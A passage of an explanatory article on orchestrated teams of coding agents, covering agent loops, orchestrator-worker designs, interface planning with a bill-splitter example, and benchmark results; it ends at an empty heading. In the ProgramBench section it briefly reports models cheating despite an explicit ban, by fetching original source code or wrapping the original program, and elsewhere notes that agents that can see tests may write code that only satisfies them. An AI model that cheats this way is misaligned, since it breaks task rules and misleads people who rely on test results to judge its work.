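# Teams of specialised coding agents directed by an orchestrating agent

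## Coding agents, orchestrators and the name "mixture of experts"

An orchestrated team of coding agents is a group of AI systems that build or change a piece of software together, directed by one agent called the orchestrator. The orchestrator splits the job into parts and gives each part to another agent, called a worker. It then checks the workers' results, sends corrections and assembles the finished software. Some developers call such a team a "mixture of experts", a name taken from a neural-network design that works quite differently. Every worker makes its own calls to a language model, so a team usually costs more to run than one agent. The practical question is therefore when a team produces better software than a single agent given the same money or time.

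### The loop of a single coding agent

A language model by itself only takes in and produces text. A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading files, writing code, running commands and acting on the output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex combines the user's request with general instructions and a list of available tools, and sends them to the model as a prompt. The model returns either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. Codex runs the requested command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final message. The main product is often the code changed along the way, and the final message may only say that the work is finished.

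Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives an example from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. When told to fix failing tests, the agent might run the tests, read the errors, find and read the relevant source files, edit them and run the tests again. Each result determines the next step, and nobody has to specify the sequence beforehand.

The harness is the software around the model. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes it as the scaffold that manages the model's context, tools, prompts and control flow. In a team, the harness also starts the other agents, carries messages between them and enforces limits on what each may access.

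One of the harness's main functions is to limit how much text is sent to the model. Every request to the model includes the conversation so far, so the prompt grows with each pass through the loop. The context window is the most text the model can process in one call, including its own answer, and is measured in tokens (short pieces of text). A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, which may fill the window. Codex and Claude Code both respond by compacting the conversation, replacing it with something shorter. Anthropic warns Claude Code users that compaction may remove detailed instructions from early in the conversation.

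Software suits this way of working because a computer can check much of it. An automated test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* attributes agents' success at coding partly to such tests, which measure the quality of the work and give the agent feedback as it works. The guide adds that people still need to review whether a solution fits the wider system, which tests may not cover. Researchers who compare agents usually grade the finished program with tests the agents never see, because an agent that could read them might write code that satisfies them and little else.

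### The orchestrator and its workers

Anthropic described the arrangement in December 2024 under the name "orchestrator-workers". In *Orchestrator workers* (2024), a page of sample code, a central model analyses the task, decides on the subtasks, delegates them to other models and combines their results. The orchestrator has to choose the subtasks after it has seen the task, so running several models in parallel on a fixed list of jobs does not count. This matters in programming because the number of files to change, and the kind of change each one needs, are often unclear at the start.

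OpenAI's *Subagents*, part of the documentation for Codex, gives an example in which the settings window of a web application fails to save and a user asks Codex to investigate with three workers. The browser debugger opens the application, reproduces the fault and records the exact steps and any error output, but has instructions not to edit the application's code. The code mapper, which has permission only to read files, finds the code behind the window. Once the fault is clear, a third worker makes the smallest change that repairs it and checks only the behaviour it changed. The orchestrator starts these workers, waits for their results and gives the user a single answer. The message that tells a worker what to do is its work order, and the message it sends back is its handoff report. Each worker also has an expert role, a speciality that can come from its prompt, tools, model or training.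 In this example, the roles come from the workers' prompts, tools and models, but not their training. The mapper runs on a smaller and cheaper model than the debugger.

Much of the case for this arrangement is that it keeps unneeded detail out of the orchestrator's context window. According to Anthropic's documentation, each worker in Claude Code has its own context window and returns only a summary to the orchestrator. Search results and long error logs therefore stay out of the conversation where the user and the orchestrator decide what to build. OpenAI gives the same reason for Codex, and uses the term "context rot" for the decline in a model's performance as the conversation fills with less relevant detail. The drawback is that a worker's summary may leave out something the orchestrator needs. OpenAI advises starting with parallel workers for reading, testing and summarising, and being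 more careful when several agents write code at once, because their edits can conflict.

### Where the name "mixture of experts" comes from

In machine learning, a mixture of experts is a neural network, or one layer of a network, made of several smaller networks called experts and a further network called the gate. The idea dates from the early 1990s. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, turned it into a component for very large language models. For an input x, the output y is

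y = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, gᵢ(x) is the weight that the gate gives to that expert, and the sum runs over all the experts. Suppose there are four experts and the gate produces the weights 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0. The output is then 0.7 times the output of expert 1 plus 0.3 times the output of expert 2, and the computer can skip experts 3 and 4 altogether. Skipping is the point of the design, since the network can hold far more parameters than it uses on any one input. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a layer with 64 experts of which only two contribute to each prediction.

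The gate scores every expert, keeps the k highest scores and turns them into weights that add up to one. All other experts get a weight of zero. In the language models that Shazeer and colleagues built, the gate chose experts separately at each position in the text, so neighbouring words could go to different experts. The gate and the experts were trained together, by the same procedure. Nobody assigned subjects to the experts, which came to specialise in patterns of grammar and meaning because the gate kept sending them similar inputs. Without a correction, the gate tended to favour the same few experts, which then learned faster and were chosen even more often. Shazeer and colleagues had to add a penalty for uneven use.

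A team of coding agents resembles a mixture-of-experts network in sending work to specialists, but in little else. The orchestrator assigns whole tasks, such as finding the cause of a fault, by writing instructions in ordinary language, whereas the network's gate computes weights to route the numbers that represent a single word or part of a word. Developers of most coding-agent teams do not train the orchestrator and the workers together. A network can combine two outputs by adding lists of numbers in proportion 0.7 to 0.3, but two pieces of code can't be averaged this way, so an agent has to read them and make them fit together.

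The "experts" in a team of coding agents are often copies of the same model. By default, a worker in Claude Code runs on the same model as the conversation that started it, and Codex has a similar default. Unlike experts in a neural mixture, which have different parameters and have learned different things, copies of one model prompted as "database programmer" and "tester" have learned exactly the same things. If such a team does better than one agent, the gain has to come from something other than differences in what the agents have learned, perhaps from the separate context windows, the extra computation or having a second agent check the work.

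"Mixture of agents" is a different method. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024), Wang, Wang and colleagues gave the same prompt to several language models, called proposers. Another language model, the aggregator, received all the answers, was warned that some might be wrong, and wrote one combined answer. The method can use several layers, with the models in each layer receiving the previous layer's answers. Six open models in three layers scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a judge model compares answers with those of a reference model, while GPT-4 Omni alone scored 57.5%. Those models are now long out of date. Later work has complicated the idea that the method works because the models vary. *VeriMoA* (2025), which applies the method to hardware design, cites an analysis in which the quality of the proposers mattered more than their diversity,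 and one variant samples a single strong model several times.

The neural mixture of experts inspired Wang and colleagues' method, but it has no gate that picks out a few sub-networks. Every proposer in their method answers the whole question, whereas an orchestrator divides the question among agents.

In practice, developers use these names interchangeably. Google Labs, Google's outlet for experimental products, has published a coding system called MoMoA, short for "Mixture of Mixture of Agents". Google Labs' *An Orchestrated Dynamic Mixture of Mixture of Agents* starts from "a Mixture of Agents / Experts", meaning an orchestrator with workers for individual tasks. MoMoA's orchestrator breaks the user's request into "work phases". For each phase, a language model picks a "room", such as engineering or documentation, and two "expert personas" to work in it. A persona is mainly text at the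 start of the prompt, though it can also specify a model and how random the model's answers should be. A cautious senior developer might share a room with a creative one, with both instructed to question each other's assumptions. The two take turns until they agree that the task is complete, then report to the orchestrator, which cannot see their conversation. When the orchestrator judges the project finished, it must start a validation phase, and it continues until validation succeeds or the project looks impossible.

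All this checking is slow. MoMoA needs at least seven model calls, even where one would have produced the right answer. Google Labs argues that a mistake has to get past several agents that do not share a chat history, so one agent's confidence in an answer does not carry over to the others. That is plausible, although agents running on the same model may still make the same mistakes. The company also reports that MoMoA on its smaller Flash models often produces better results than a simple single agent on the larger Pro models, but it publishes no figures.

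### From role-playing teams to standard products

The first well-known teams, such as ChatDev and MetaGPT in 2023, gave language models the job titles of a software company and had them pass work from one role to the next. By 2026 delegation was an ordinary feature of commercial coding agents. OpenAI released subagents, its word for workers, to all Codex users on 16 March 2026. Willison (2026), in *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex*, found them very similar to those already in Claude Code and noted that coding agents now widely supported the pattern. At first Codex started workers only when a user explicitly asked for them. According to OpenAI, newer versions of Codex on a user's own computer also delegate when a project's instruction files call for it, and ChatGPT at its "Ultra" setting can delegate without any request if parallel work would clearly improve speed or quality. The model,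 instead of the user, therefore now makes some of the decisions about when to use a team and spend money on it.

### Two tests of building software from scratch

Many tests of coding agents involve small repairs to an existing program, which leave an orchestrator little work to divide. Two newer benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing systems) require agents to write a whole program.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) turns 200 open-source projects into tasks. The agent receives a working copy of a program and its documentation, and must write new source code that behaves in the same way. It can run the program any number of times but cannot read its code. The agent chooses the programming language, the files and the internal structure. The original programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg, with a median of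 8,635 lines of code.

Hidden tests grade only the new program's behaviour, checking, for example, whether it prints the same text or creates the same files as the original. Yang and colleagues had an agent write these tests by exploring the original program and its source code, then discarded any test that the original did not pass reliably or that a dummy program could pass. A typical task has about 770 tests. The main score is the share of tasks on which the new program passes every test. At launch in May 2026, nine models were tested, each working as a single agent, and all of them scored zero. A looser score counts tasks on which the program passes at least 95% of tests. Yang and colleagues also report the share of individual tests passed, but treat it as useful only for comparing systems, since one failed test can point to a basic flaw.

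Because the originals are public, an agent could look for the source code instead of working it out. The task instructions in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) forbid both this and wrapping the original program in a thin layer of new code. Instructions alone do not appear to be enough. Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access and a similar ban, and for three of them a panel of AI judges flagged 20% to 36% of tasks for cheating, though the judges often disagreed. The standard version of ProgramBench therefore blocks internet access, but a model may still remember some of the code from its training.

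*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), often shortened to NL2Repo, has 104 tasks. In each, the agent starts with an empty folder and a written specification, and must build a complete Python library, a package of code for other programs to use. The specifications average about 18,800 tokens. Human annotators wrote them from existing libraries and described every function and class that the tests use, including its inputs and outputs. The hidden tests are those the original developers wrote for each library. The score is the average share of these tests that the new libraries pass, and the best system at launch in December 2025 scored about 40%. An agent can therefore earn a respectable score without finishing any library, which isn't possible under ProgramBench's main score.

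The two benchmarks also require different amounts of planning from an orchestrator. An NL2Repo specification defines the library's interface (the functions, data types and guarantees that other code relies on) and lists the expected folders, so an orchestrator could divide the work along those lines. In ProgramBench, the orchestrator has to discover what the program does and decide for itself how to divide it into parts.

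## Dividing a program into interfaces that separate agents can implement

Before workers can build parts of a program in parallel, the orchestrator has to decide what the parts are and what each one may assume about the others. Those assumptions are the interfaces. A worker that has another part's interface can write code that uses that part before the part has been written.

A small command-line bill splitter will serve as the example throughout. Friends on a trip keep a text file of shared expenses, and the program reads the file and prints who should pay whom. A single agent would probably write it faster than a team, but it is large enough to show each step of dividing a program and one way the division can fail.

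### Listing what the program must do

The orchestrator reads the specification and lists the program's capabilities before planning any files. The bill splitter must read the expenses, split each among the people who shared it, work out how much each person owes or is owed, choose payments that settle the debts, and print those payments.

Some research systems store this list as a graph. In *RPG* (2025), the graph links a program's capabilities and records which data flow between them, and the system then builds the code in dependency order. *Repo0* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2026) keeps two graphs, one of requirements and one of the components that will meet them. A separate record links the two graphs, because a requirement may need several components, each of which may also serve other requirements. The system can use this record to check that every requirement has a component.

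### Parnas's rule for drawing boundaries

The usual rule for dividing a program into modules (parts that one person or group can build separately) is information hiding, which Parnas proposed in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972). Each module should hide one design decision from all the others. Parnas recommended starting with a list of decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and giving each its own module.

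Parnas compared two designs for a program that makes an index. The program takes lines of text, forms every variant of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and lists all the variants in alphabetical order. The first design has a module for each processing step, and the modules share tables in memory. If a programmer changes how those tables store the text, every module has to change. In the second design, one module stores the lines, and the others access them only through functions, such as one that returns a given character of a given word. The same change affects only the module that stores the lines. The second design also has simpler interfaces, mostly function names and parameter types, so Parnas expected that separate groups could start work much earlier. A team of agents gets the same advantage.

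The bill splitter divides into four modules. The parser hides the format of the expense file, the ledger hides how the program records and splits costs, the settlement module hides the method for choosing payments, and the report hides the layout of the output. This division satisfies Parnas's rule, because a new file format would change only the parser and a new layout only the report. It does so even though the modules follow the order of processing, and Parnas warned against simply turning the steps of a flowchart into modules. The division would break the rule if the report read the ledger's internal records directly.

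Coupling, the degree to which a change in one part can break another, is low at these boundaries because the parts on either side share few assumptions. Splitting the ledger itself between two workers would be a poor choice, since both halves would depend on how it stores every debt.

### Writing the interfaces

The orchestrator next writes down what each module offers. In the programming language Python, a first version might look like this:

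```python
# model.py: data that several modules share
class Expense:
    payer: str
    amount: int        # in cents, above zero
    people: list[str]  # who shares the cost; at least one, no repeats

class Transfer:
    debtor: str
    creditor: str
    amount: int        # in cents, above zero

# parser.py
def parse(text: str) -> list[Expense]
    # raises ParseError, with the line number, if a line breaks the format

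# ledger.py
def shares(amount: int, people: list[str]) -> dict[str, int]
    # splits the amount equally; returns each person's share in cents
def balances(expenses: list[Expense]) -> dict[str, int]
    # returns what each person paid minus that person's shares, in cents

# settlement.py
def settle(balances: dict[str, int]) -> list[Transfer]
    # returns payments that bring every balance to zero

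# report.py
def render(transfers: list[Transfer]) -> str
    # returns one line per payment, such as "Ben pays Ana 3.33"
```

Each line that starts with `def` is a typed signature, which gives the function's name, the type of each input and the type of the result. For example, `shares` takes a whole number and a list of names and returns a number for each name. The comments supply what the types leave out, including units, errors and guarantees. If the parser returned 10 for ten dollars and the ledger read it as ten cents, both would satisfy the type `int`, but the totals would be wrong. Because the parser guarantees that an expense has at least one person, the ledger never divides by zero.

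Some software needs specifications that cover more than function signatures. In *Component-based Development for the Era of AI Coding Agents*, Bureš, Plášil and colleagues (2026) write specifications for programs on small embedded chips, where components with correct signatures can still cause faults. One component may keep using a piece of data after the call that passed it has ended, so the caller must not delete it. A function that runs inside a timer may delay every other timer if it takes too long. Their specifications therefore include who owns each piece of data, where each function runs, the order in which components start and the tests each must pass. They treat the specification as the only authority, so they change it first and an agent then produces the code from it. So far they have tried this on one application with four components. They found that too much detail was also a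 problem, and moved recurring technical points into general instructions for all components.

### Owners, stubs and the order of work

Every file then gets one owner. In *CodeTeam* (2026), a system that also settles interfaces before any coding starts, this rule prevents two workers from editing the same file at once. Interfaces need owners too. One orchestrated rebuild of the Lua programming language failed at an interface that nobody owned. In the bill splitter, the orchestrator owns the shared file `model.py`, which defines each concept once. Without such a file, separate planners may build the same concept twice, as happened in a large project built by agents.

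Suppose the orchestrator estimates the work as follows:

| File | Owner | Imports | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| model.py | orchestrator | nothing | 5 |
| parser.py | worker 1 | model.py | 20 |
| ledger.py | worker 2 | model.py | 15 |
| settlement.py | worker 3 | model.py | 25 |
| report.py | worker 4 | model.py | 10 |
| main.py, which calls the four modules in turn | orchestrator | the four modules | 10 |

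The "Imports" column describes a dependency graph, with links from `model.py` to each of the four modules and from each of those to `main.py`. The graph's critical path is the longest chain of jobs in which each job has to wait for the one before. Here it runs through `model.py`, `settlement.py` and `main.py` and takes 5 + 25 + 10 = 40 minutes. Extra workers can't finish the program sooner unless someone divides or speeds up a job on that path. Fewer workers might finish just as soon, since one could write both the ledger and the report in 25 minutes while another writes the settlement module.

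The path is short only because the interfaces were defined first. When the program runs, data pass from the parser to the ledger, then to the settlement module and the report. If each worker waited for a working version of the module that supplies its data, the jobs would run one after another and take 85 minutes, as long as one agent would need to do them all.

To let workers start early, the orchestrator or the harness can supply stubs, which are placeholder functions with the right names and inputs but no working code. In *AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the harness generates stubs from each declared interface. Each stub sits in the file where the real function will go, so other modules can import it, and it raises an error if called before that function is written. In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026), a manager agent adds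 any stubs a task needs before it delegates work.

Geng and Neubig's manager also decides the order of work. A part is ready only when the team has finished and merged everything that the part depends on. The manager favours ready parts that allow tests to run sooner. It gives files that depend heavily on one another to the same worker, and forbids workers to change certain shared files. Geng and Neubig adopted the dependency graph because, in early trials, agents that could split the task however they liked missed important parts of it.

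### The leftover cent

The first version of the bill splitter's interface has a gap. Suppose Ana pays $10.00 for a dinner that she shares with Ben and Cy. The ledger worker divides 1,000 cents by three, drops the remainder and returns 333 for each person. The worker's own tests expect 333, so they pass. Ana paid 1,000 and her share is 333, so her balance is 667. Ben and Cy each have a balance of −333, so the three balances add up to 1 cent when they should add up to 0.

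The settlement worker has assumed that balances always add up to zero, which is true if every cent is charged to somebody. Its code repeatedly makes the person who owes the most pay the person who is owed the most, until nobody is owed anything. The worker has no real ledger to test with, so it makes up balances such as 600, −300 and −300, and its tests pass as well. In the assembled program, Ben and Cy each pay Ana 333 cents, but she is still owed one cent. The code looks for another debtor, finds none and crashes.

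The interface had no rule for the leftover cent, so neither worker broke it. An automatic check of the interface would not have helped. Xue and colleagues' harness, for example, compares each finished module with its declared interface and rejects modules with missing functions, wrong parameters or leftover stubs. It does not run the code, leaving behaviour to the workers' tests, so both bill-splitter modules would pass.

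Financial software has a standard remedy. Money's *Allocation*, a documentation page for a programming library, describes how to round every share down and then hand out the remaining cents one by one, starting with whoever lost the most in the rounding. Betterment's *A Functional Approach to Penny-Precise Allocation* describes the company's use of the largest remainder method, which guarantees that the payments add up to the exact total. In an equal split, however, everybody loses the same fraction of a cent, so the interface needs a further rule to break the tie. The order of the names will do:

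```python
def shares(amount: int, people: list[str]) -> dict[str, int]
    # splits the amount equally, in cents
    # guarantee: the shares add up to the amount
    # leftover cents go, one each, to the first people in the list
    # example: 1000 for Ana, Ben, Cy gives Ana 334, Ben 333, Cy 333
```

The guarantee holds for any amount. Dividing A cents among n people gives a quotient q and a remainder r smaller than n, with A = nq + r. The first r people pay q + 1 cents and the other n − r people pay q, so the total is r(q + 1) + (n − r)q = nq + r = A. Ana's balance is now 666, which Ben's and Cy's payments cover exactly. The ledger worker has to change one function, and the settlement worker's code stays the same.

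The settlement module relies only on the sum, so it works no matter who pays the extra cent. Parnas thought an interface should reveal as little as possible. He called one of his own interfaces a design error because it specified the order of the rearranged lines, which the other modules did not need. By that standard, the rule about names belongs in the interface only because it affects what users see and hidden tests may compare the printed text exactly.

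A contract test checks such a promise. The orchestrator derives it from the interface before either worker writes any code, so that neither worker's assumptions shape the test. For the ledger, the test could try every amount from 1 to 1,000 cents with groups of one to ten people and check that the shares always add up. A second test could pass the ledger's real balances to the settlement module. *AsynCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work at the same time, similarly includes checks for each dependency on the part that supplies it, the part that uses it and the assembled program. Only the checks on the assembled program determine whether the dependency counts as satisfied.

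In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested how much such gaps matter by giving 51 small programming tasks to Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. Each task was to write a class, a bundle of functions that share stored data. Either one agent wrote the whole class, or two agents each wrote half of the functions without communicating. With full descriptions, the single agent's code passed 89% of the tests and the pair's code passed 58%. With bare signatures, the figures fell to 56% and 25%.

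The experiment made agreement unusually hard. Chacón Sartori told one agent to store data as lists and the other to use dictionaries, gave them alternating functions from the same class, and showed neither agent the code that sets up the shared data. Under Parnas's rule, such closely linked functions would have stayed together. Even when both agents could see the set-up code, the pair scored about 16 percentage points below the single agent on average.

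In a second experiment, a third agent merged the work of two agents that had seen only signatures. When the merging agent also had only signatures, the merged code passed 53% of the tests, and adding an automatic report of conflicts between the two halves did not improve this. When it had the full description and no report, the merged code passed 89%. This strongly supports writing fuller interfaces but is little reason to use a team, because a single agent with the full description had passed 88%.

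### Choosing the division with an algorithm

An orchestrator usually judges for itself which files belong together. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, calculate the grouping. They treat the choice as a trade-off between time and communication, which they write as

T(P) = W(P) + α C(P)

where P is a way of dividing the files into groups, with one agent per group. W(P) is the length of the critical path, counting the time files spend waiting because one agent has to write them in turn. C(P) is the total strength of the dependencies that cross from one group to another, and α sets how much those crossings cost. The aim is to find the division with the smallest T.

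For the bill splitter, a single agent gives W = 85 minutes and C = 0. Giving each file to a separate agent reduces W to 40 minutes but makes all eight import links cross a boundary. The team is better only if αC, the time those eight crossings add, is less than 45 minutes.

Yang and colleagues' system, Co-Coder, first has a language model write a blueprint that lists each file's functions and the files it imports. A second model call scores the blueprint, and the system revises it up to three times if the score is too low. Co-Coder uses the size of each file's interface to estimate how long the file will take to implement. It estimates the strength of each dependency from the names that two files share, giving more weight to names that a file defines than to names it only uses.

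It then forms the groups in three steps:

1. Co-Coder removes the hubs. A file that more than 40% of the other files import gets a group of its own, so that it doesn't hold up any other group. Files that themselves import more than 40% of the others go into one integration group.
2. An algorithm called Infomap groups the remaining files. It models a walker that moves at random from file to file and is more likely to follow strong dependencies than weak ones. A good group is one in which the walker tends to stay for a long time, since few strong dependencies then lead out of it.
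3. Co-Coder looks for files that nothing else in their group depends on and that share their one supplier with another file in the group. These files can run in parallel, so each gets its own group.

Co-Coder makes a file available to its agent as soon as all the files it depends on are complete. It therefore waits for finished code where Xue and colleagues' system would use stubs. Waiting takes more time, but it lets the agent see what the other files do.

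In the bill splitter, `model.py` and `main.py` are both hubs, and the other four files are in separate groups because none of them imports another. The import graph has no link between the ledger and the settlement module, although the leftover cent showed that one depends on the other's arithmetic. Grouping files by their imports can miss dependencies like this.

Yang and colleagues tested Co-Coder on 28 Python projects from two benchmarks, running each project three times. The ten DevEval projects average about 240 lines of code, and the 18 CodeProjectEval projects about 2,400. All the systems used the same model, GPT-5 mini, and started from the same kind of blueprint. The table gives the average share of hidden tests passed, the time and the cost per project.

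| Arrangement | DevEval | CodeProjectEval |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 56.8%, 800 s, $0.25 | 20.1%, 2,756 s, $1.03 |
| One agent per file | 57.7%, 806 s, $0.36 | 23.3%, 1,771 s, $1.65 |
| Claude Code agent team | 54.1%, 536 s, $0.23 | 16.3%, 680 s, $0.38 |
| Co-Coder | 68.1%, 442 s, $0.18 | 34.1%, 1,315 s, $0.67 |

Co-Coder passed more tests than the single agent in about half the time and, surprisingly for a team, at lower cost. This is probably because several short conversations can cost less than one long one, whose prompt keeps growing. Co-Coder's lead was larger on projects with more dependencies per file. Using one agent per file cost the most on both benchmarks and gained little, which suggests that a careless division can waste most of the benefit of extra agents.

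The results do not isolate the effect of the grouping, because Co-Coder also differs from the one-agent-per-file system in how it schedules work. For one small project, `lice`, it put both files into a single group, so there was no division of labour. It still cut the average time from 514 to 325 seconds and the cost from $0.16 to $0.10, so part of its advantage must come from something other than the grouping. Claude Code's poor result may also be a poor measure of Claude Code itself, which here ran on another company's model through an adapter. Absolute scores on the larger projects were low, and no arrangement passed any test on the web framework Flask. GPT-5 mini is a small model from 2025, and a stronger model working alone might leave less room for improvement.

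When almost every file in a program depends on almost every other, Co-Coder puts them all into one group and a single agent does the work. Yang and colleagues list this as a limitation, but it seems sensible, because there is no good place to divide such a program.

### Enforcing the division with program code

An orchestrator that works from a prompt may skip a step or pass on an incomplete result. *Runtime-Structured Task Decomposition for Agentic Coding Systems* (Asthana, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives control of the sequence to ordinary program code. The code calls a language model only for narrow questions and checks each answer against a schema, a machine-readable list of the required fields and their types. If a field is missing, the code withholds the answer from later steps and calls the model again with the error message in the prompt.

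Asthana and colleagues compared three designs on two tasks, ten times each, using the older model GPT-4. One task was to fix three bugs in a two-file program, and the other was to find out why a payment service had run out of memory. The first design put everything into one prompt. The second used a fixed sequence of steps and, after a failure, repeated the failed step and the later ones. The third repeated only the failed step. All three designs solved both tasks every time, so the comparison concerns only cost.

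Real failures were rare, at 2 in 100 steps on the memory task and none on the other, so Asthana and colleagues simulated one by removing a field from a step's input. On the memory task, recovery took 904 tokens with the single prompt, 1,632 with the fixed sequence and 436 with the selective design. Recovery therefore took more tokens when the task was divided, unless the program could also rerun one step without repeating the others.

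Dividing the task used far more tokens than it saved. A normal run on the memory task took 904 tokens with one prompt and 2,716 with the selective design, which is 1,812 more. Each failure saved 468 tokens, so the selective design would use fewer tokens overall only if each run had about four failures. Longer tasks might change this balance, since repeating a whole day's work takes many more tokens than repeating one short prompt. Developers had also defined the steps beforehand as stages of an investigation, whereas an orchestrator has to divide a new program into modules. The schema check does carry over to a team, where it could catch an incomplete handoff report. Like Xue and colleagues' check, it would not detect a missing cent if all the fields were present.

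### When the right division is unknown at the start

All of this assumes that the orchestrator can find good boundaries before anyone has written the program. Chen and colleagues object that it often can't, because writing the code shows which parts belong together and which dependencies are tangled. Parnas noticed the flaw in his own interface only in hindsight, even though a good programmer could write the program in a week or two. The problem is worse for tasks like those in ProgramBench than for those in NL2Repo, because the NL2Repo tasks supply the interface.

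One response is to treat the first division as a draft. Repo0, Chen and colleagues' system, repeatedly splits, merges and revises components. It splits a component that has many requirements but low cohesion, which is the fraction of possible links between those requirements that actually exist. For example, a component with three requirements has three possible links, so a single actual link gives it a cohesion of 1/3. When two components serve largely the same requirements, the system merges them if a language model confirms the merge. It stops when a full round produces no splits or merges.

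Chen and colleagues tested Repo0 on six well-known Python projects with two models, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Compared with the system in *RPG*, which plans once, Repo0 covered 5 to 20 percentage points more of the required functions, and its pass rate was 8 to 30 points higher. When the language model decided freely when to split and merge components, instead of following numerical rules, it tended to create too many, and the code became less correct. These results support revising a plan, but they only partly answer the objection, because Repo0 fixes the boundaries before it generates any code and afterwards changes only the description of a component or its interface.

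Xue and colleagues' system allows interfaces to change while workers are coding. Each worker registers the functions it uses from other modules. When a function's owner changes its interface, the harness notifies every worker that registered the function, and none of them can finish before reading the new version. In one set of runs on NL2Repo with Claude Opus 4.6, interface changes triggered these notices in 62% of tasks. The harness can't check whether a worker has adapted its code correctly, so a contract test is still necessary.

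The system also makes workers share other findings through structured records. Across five models and three benchmarks, it scored an average of 0.52, compared with 0.47 for a single agent, and used 46% more tokens. A team with the same plan and division of modules, but with ordinary messages between workers, scored only about 0.41, so sensible module boundaries were not enough to make that team better than one agent. Xue and colleagues estimated that such a team used 22% of its tokens on NL2Repo for rework after workers had made incompatible decisions at module boundaries.

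A revision takes more work when more workers relied on the old version. Repairing the leftover cent affected one function, because no other module depended on how the ledger divided an expense. Switching the program from whole cents to fractions of a cent would affect all four modules, since every interface uses that unit. An orchestrator that is unsure of its division therefore has reason to settle the widely shared decisions first, perhaps by having one agent build a rough version of the whole program, and to delegate only the parts whose interfaces have stopped changing.

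## Guidance, feedback and merging while the agents work

Once the orchestrator has divided a program, it directs the work in a loop. As pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, the loop looks like this:

```
divide the task into parts with interfaces
while unfinished parts and money remain:
    for each ready part without a worker:
        send a work order          # the worker builds and tests
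    take the next handoff report
    check that part                # run tests, read the changed code
    if the check fails:
        send feedback to the worker
    else:
        merge the part into the main copy
        test the whole program
        if a test fails, send feedback to the part's owner
    revise the plan if necessary
run the final tests and stop
```

*Context Engineering for Multi-Agent LLM Code Assistants* (Haseeb, 2025) describes a simple system built on Claude Code for a web application of about 180,000 lines. The orchestrator gets a plan from one worker and gives each step to a specialist. It then runs the project's tests and returns any error output to the worker responsible. Once the tests pass, another worker reads all the changes. Haseeb found this more reliable than a single agent, but the evidence is a set of qualitative examples from one project.

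### The work order

A worker usually can't see the orchestrator's conversation, so the work order must include everything the worker needs. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (Lu, Tjoa and Cirac, 2026) used a team of agents to translate a theorem from physics into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. For each task, the orchestrator chose the worker's role and model, wrote the instructions, and listed the files to edit and the files to read. It could also attach notes from earlier workers, such as a list of statements known to be false, so that new workers did not repeat failed attempts.

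Geng and Neubig's orchestrator writes its orders in a fixed, machine-readable format that names the file and the functions to write. Each order summarises the relevant parts of the project and describes any unfinished functions that the worker will depend on, so the worker doesn't have to explore the project again. The orchestrator is not allowed to include code, so it describes the required behaviour and leaves the implementation to the worker.

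In the bill splitter, the order for the ledger might read:

```
Build:    shares and balances, in ledger.py
Read:     model.py and the interfaces of the other modules
Edit:     ledger.py and test_ledger.py only
Promise:  shares add up to the amount; leftover cents go,
          one each, to the first people in the list
Example:  1000 for Ana, Ben, Cy gives Ana 334, Ben 333, Cy 333
Check:    write and run your own tests before reporting
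Report:   what works, what is unfinished, and anything in the
          interface that seems wrong or unclear
```

The orchestrator has not shown the worker its contract test, which tries many amounts and group sizes. Sharing the test would probably save a round of feedback, but the worker might then fit its code to the test.

While the workers build, the orchestrator can wait or do other work, and both choices have drawbacks. Geng and Neubig's orchestrator continues to explore the project until the first worker finishes. It then gives that worker a new task at once, or leaves it idle if every remaining task depends on unfinished code. An orchestrator that keeps working fills its context window. When Lu and colleagues' system shortens the orchestrator's conversation, it keeps the list of running workers and open tasks so that the orchestrator doesn't start the same work twice.

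### Fresh workers and resumed ones

For a second task, the orchestrator can resume a worker's old conversation or start a fresh worker. OpenDev, an open-source coding agent that Bui (2026) describes in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, starts each worker with an empty conversation and only the tools its role allows. This keeps irrelevant material from earlier tasks out of the conversation, but the new worker may have to read files that an earlier worker has already read. A resumed worker still has the contents of those files in its conversation, though other workers may have changed the files since.

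In *Long Live the Librarian!*, Cho, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured the overhead of this rereading in two existing orchestrated teams, HyperAgent and BOAD. They used 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of repairs to real Python projects, and ran both teams on open models from the Qwen3.6 family. Writing a token took 30 to 1,000 times as much energy as reading one, and the workers wrote far more than they needed to, repeatedly looking up the same code and copying or paraphrasing it in their reports.

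Cho and colleagues replaced each team's search worker with one they call the Librarian. It keeps a single conversation for the whole task, and it only looks things up, leaving diagnosis and editing to other agents. Its reports cite files and line numbers, and the harness gives the orchestrator the code at those lines. Each new query begins with a "freshness report", a list of the lines that other agents have edited since the last query.

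The Librarian cut the teams' energy use by 11% to 25% on these tasks, and by about 30% on 100 tasks from a newer benchmark. The share of tasks solved stayed about the same. Keeping the conversation contributed least to this reduction. When Cho and colleagues removed that feature from HyperAgent, energy use rose by 20 kilojoules per task. It rose by 62 kilojoules when the Librarian had to copy out code instead of pointing to it, and by 38 when the Librarian also took on analysis. A team that prefers fresh workers could therefore probably get much of the reduction by having its handoff reports point to code.

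The Librarian made the two teams less wasteful, but on one of the models they still used 91 and 72 kilojoules per task, while a single agent used 57.

### A report of success and a failed test

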